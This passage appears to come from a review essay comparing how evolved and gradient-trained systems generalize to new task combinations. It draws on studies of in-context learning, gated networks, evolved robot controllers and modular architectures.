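*In-Context Learning Before Specialisation* (2026) adds a theory of how the balance between general and specialized solutions changes during training. In its model, documents come from a set of topics, which play the role of tasks. If there are enough topics, the general solution appears first, but a solution specialized for the training topics eventually replaces it. The more topics there are, the longer the general solution lasts. Raventós and colleagues saw no such reversal above their threshold. Their training may have been too short, or regression may differ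 from the topic model. The reversal resembles the overfitting that Kouvaris and colleagues observed in gene networks.

The variety of training tasks matters as well as their number. In *When can in-context learning generalize out of task distribution?*, Goddard, Smith and colleagues (2025) varied how widely a transformer's training tasks were spread. Each task was a direction in ten-dimensional space, and all training tasks lay within a certain angle of one central direction. When that angle was less than about 120 degrees, the transformer did well on new tasks within the range and worse on those outside it. When the angle was larger, it did about equally well on tasks in every direction.

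The experiment shows that training need not cover every task, but the tasks left out were few and closely related to the training tasks. In ten dimensions, a training range of 120 degrees already covers about 94 percent of all directions. When Goddard and colleagues added noise to the answers, the shift to generalizing came at about 135 degrees, which covers more than 99 percent. Every direction left out at these angles is also the exact opposite of one in the training range, so the new task only reverses the sign of each answer.

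Goddard and colleagues also varied the number of training tasks from 4 to 2,048. Networks trained on few tasks memorized them. Those trained on many similar tasks handled new ones only within the training range, while those trained on many widely spread tasks handled new ones everywhere. But specialization helped when the input contained only a few examples. In that case, networks with a narrow training range predicted better within that range than a standard regression method did. A training program that scores only familiar tasks can therefore favor the specialized solution, as selection did in the gene networks that overfitted.

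### How fast networks retrain

The closest counterpart to the circuit experiment comes from Sandbrink, Bauer and colleagues (2024), in *Flexible task abstractions emerge in linear networks with fast and bounded units*. They trained a network on three tasks, A, B and C, in alternating blocks, without any signal of which task was current. The network's output was

y = c₁W₁x + c₂W₂x + c₃W₃x

Each W is a matrix of connection strengths, and each c is a gate, a number that sets how much its matrix contributes. After this training, Sandbrink and colleagues switched to new tasks that combined the old ones. Some were sums, such as A + B, and others took alternating rows from the matrices that defined the old tasks.

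Sandbrink and colleagues compared two versions of the network. In the flexible version, the gates changed faster than the matrices, and penalties discouraged negative or very large gate values. The other version had neither feature, and they call it forgetful because learning each task overwrote what it had learned from the previous one. The flexible version learned the new combinations much faster than the forgetful version, which gained little from having practiced their parts.

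The difference arises from how gradient descent changes each part. A matrix changes in proportion to how open its gate is, so one with a closed gate keeps what it learned from an earlier task. A gate changes faster if its matrix already produces what the current task requires. At first, all the matrices follow the current task. Small differences between them then grow until each matrix serves one task, and switching tasks requires little more than opening one gate and closing another. These gates resemble the genetic triggers in the circuits because changing a few values switches between solutions stored elsewhere.

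Both versions had trained on the same tasks in the same order. Training on tasks with shared parts was therefore not enough to speed up learning, and the network also needed a way to protect and reuse what it had learned. It is uncertain how much the training history itself contributed, because measuring this would require a comparison with flexible networks trained on a single task throughout.

*Bilinear gating of motor primitives* (2026) applies a similar idea to a simulated four-legged robot. After training on eight directions of movement, its controller handled eight new ones without further changes to its connections. The design also lets the robot adapt to other new tasks by re-estimating only a small set of gate values.

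*Enhancing network modularity to mitigate catastrophic forgetting* compares an image-recognition network that alternated between two goals, Bird and Dog, with one trained on a fixed goal, Bird. Both then trained on two new goals, Cat and Ship. The more modular networks adapted better to the new goals. But the goals weren't designed from a known set of subgoals. Cats share many visual features with dogs, so a network could do well on Cat without having learned how the goals divide into parts.

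Retraining speed is easy to measure. *Sequential mastery of multiple visual tasks* (2019) counts the training trials a network needs to reach a set accuracy when a task is first introduced and each time it is reintroduced. If the tasks were built from known modules, the same count would let researchers distinguish memory from generalization.

### Evolved robot controllers

Evolved controllers are closer to the circuits because they too adapt by mutation and selection. In *Lifelong Evolution of Swarms*, Leuzzi, Jones and colleagues (2025) evolved neural networks to control a swarm of five simulated robots, which had to find boxes of a target color and carry them to a drop zone. A swarm scored one point for picking up a correct box and two for delivering it, and lost one for picking up a wrong box. The population had 300 controllers, and the target changed from red to green and back at intervals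 of 200 generations.

The population reached a best score of about 25 by the end of the first red period. Under green, it matched that score in less than half the time, and when red returned, it recovered its old score within 50 generations. The recovery reflects memory of an earlier goal, but green was a new goal when the population made its fast progress. Only the color had changed, while driving, searching and carrying stayed the same, so green resembles a novel-module goal in which most subgoals are familiar.

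However, the population had evolved under a single fixed goal, red, before the first change. Its head start was measured against random controllers, which had to evolve the whole behavior from scratch. Showing an effect of varying goals would require evolving one group under red alternating with another color and a second group under red alone for the same number of generations, then switching both to green.

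Leuzzi and colleagues also found that much of the memory lay in the population's diversity. At the end of the green period, the best controller for green scored about 2 on the red task, but another in the same population scored nearly 15. In Parter and colleagues' circuits, by contrast, each genome was close to solutions for several goals. When Leuzzi and colleagues penalized genetic distance from an earlier red controller, the best green controller's score on red rose to about 15, but its score on green fell from 32 to 21.

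Milano and colleagues evolved controllers that balance two poles on a moving cart. The slope and friction of the surface varied, as did the starting position of the cart and poles. They either kept the same set of conditions throughout evolution or replaced it with a new random set every generation or every 100 generations. They then tested the best controllers in 1,000 random conditions.

| Conditions during evolution | Best average score, out of 1,000 |
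|---|---|
| Never changed | 659 |
| Changed every generation | 710 |
| Changed every 100 generations | 760 |

Changing conditions every 10 to 200 generations worked about equally well. Milano and colleagues attribute the advantage to faster evolutionary change, because lineages that changed more tended to perform better. As with the circuits and gene networks, an intermediate rate of change was best, but these controllers received the slope and friction as inputs and had to work immediately, without further evolution. The test conditions came from the same ranges as those used during evolution and had no separate parts to recombine.

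### Is a modular structure necessary?

Redhardt and colleagues show that a network without built-in modules can give correct answers on new combinations of task modules if it is large enough and its training tasks cover those modules well. Their successful networks still represented the parts of a task separately. A linear formula could recover a task's modules from the network's activity, and it was more accurate for networks that generalized better. Networks that failed could lose this information in their deeper layers even when the input listed the modules explicitly. A network can thus keep the parts of a task distinct in its activity without giving each one its own group of connections.

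Modular wiring can help a network generalize when it matches the task. *Modular connectivity in neural networks emerges from Poisson noise-motivated regularisation* (2025) compares network designs on functions that process two inputs separately before combining them, such as the bell-shaped function exp(−x₁² − x₂²). A network with a separate channel for each input learned a quadratic function in each channel, as the formula suggests, and networks of this design could generalize far outside their training data. But the researchers chose the channels to fit the function, an advantage that evolution and ordinary training do not start with.

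Limited evidence suggests that networks with specialized parts retrain faster. In *Cortico-cerebellar modularity as an architectural inductive bias for efficient temporal learning* (2026), networks with an added module modeled on the cerebellum adapted faster after each change of task than plain networks with the same number of parameters. The tasks alternated between two types, with a new difficulty level at each change, so the study did not test new combinations. Mengistu and colleagues' results with hierarchical networks suggest that structures other than modules can also speed up adaptation.

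### How far the comparison goes

With either evolution or gradient descent, a system can learn what separate tasks have in common, but it memorizes the tasks if they vary too little. The comparison is weaker beyond that, because evolution depends on helpful mutations arising by chance, while gradient descent calculates a helpful direction for every connection at once, even when a random change would almost never help. Gradient descent therefore needs the bias toward useful variation that Parter and colleagues found in their circuits less than evolution does.

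A circuit with 12 gates is too small to hold separate solutions for many goals, but a network with millions of connections can hold them. If the input also identifies the task, the network can keep all its solutions and select one without changing any connections. Most such networks train on all their tasks mixed together, so training doesn't reward them for switching quickly when the task changes. Sandbrink and colleagues' flexible network is an exception because it benefited from long blocks of a single task.

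Predicting whether a network will solve a new combination requires knowing which modules the training tasks contain, how often each one occurs, and with which others. The amount of data is a poor substitute. *Does Data Scaling Lead to Visual Compositional Generalization?* separately varied the amount of data, the variety of concepts and the share of combinations, and found that generalization in vision models depended on diversity rather than on scale alone. For language models, *From Reasoning Traces to Reusable Modules* (2026) distinguishes between recovering reusable skills from training examples and combining those skills correctly. A list of the modules in the training data would not show whether the model had separated them.

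Such a list is available only when researchers design the tasks. Redhardt and colleagues point out that the process behind real-world data is mostly unknown, so it is still unclear which real training sets allow a network to generalize to new combinations. Retraining speed is even harder to predict. Sandbrink and colleagues trained two networks on identical tasks, and only one learned the new combinations quickly, so even a complete description of the training tasks would not have been enough to predict the difference.
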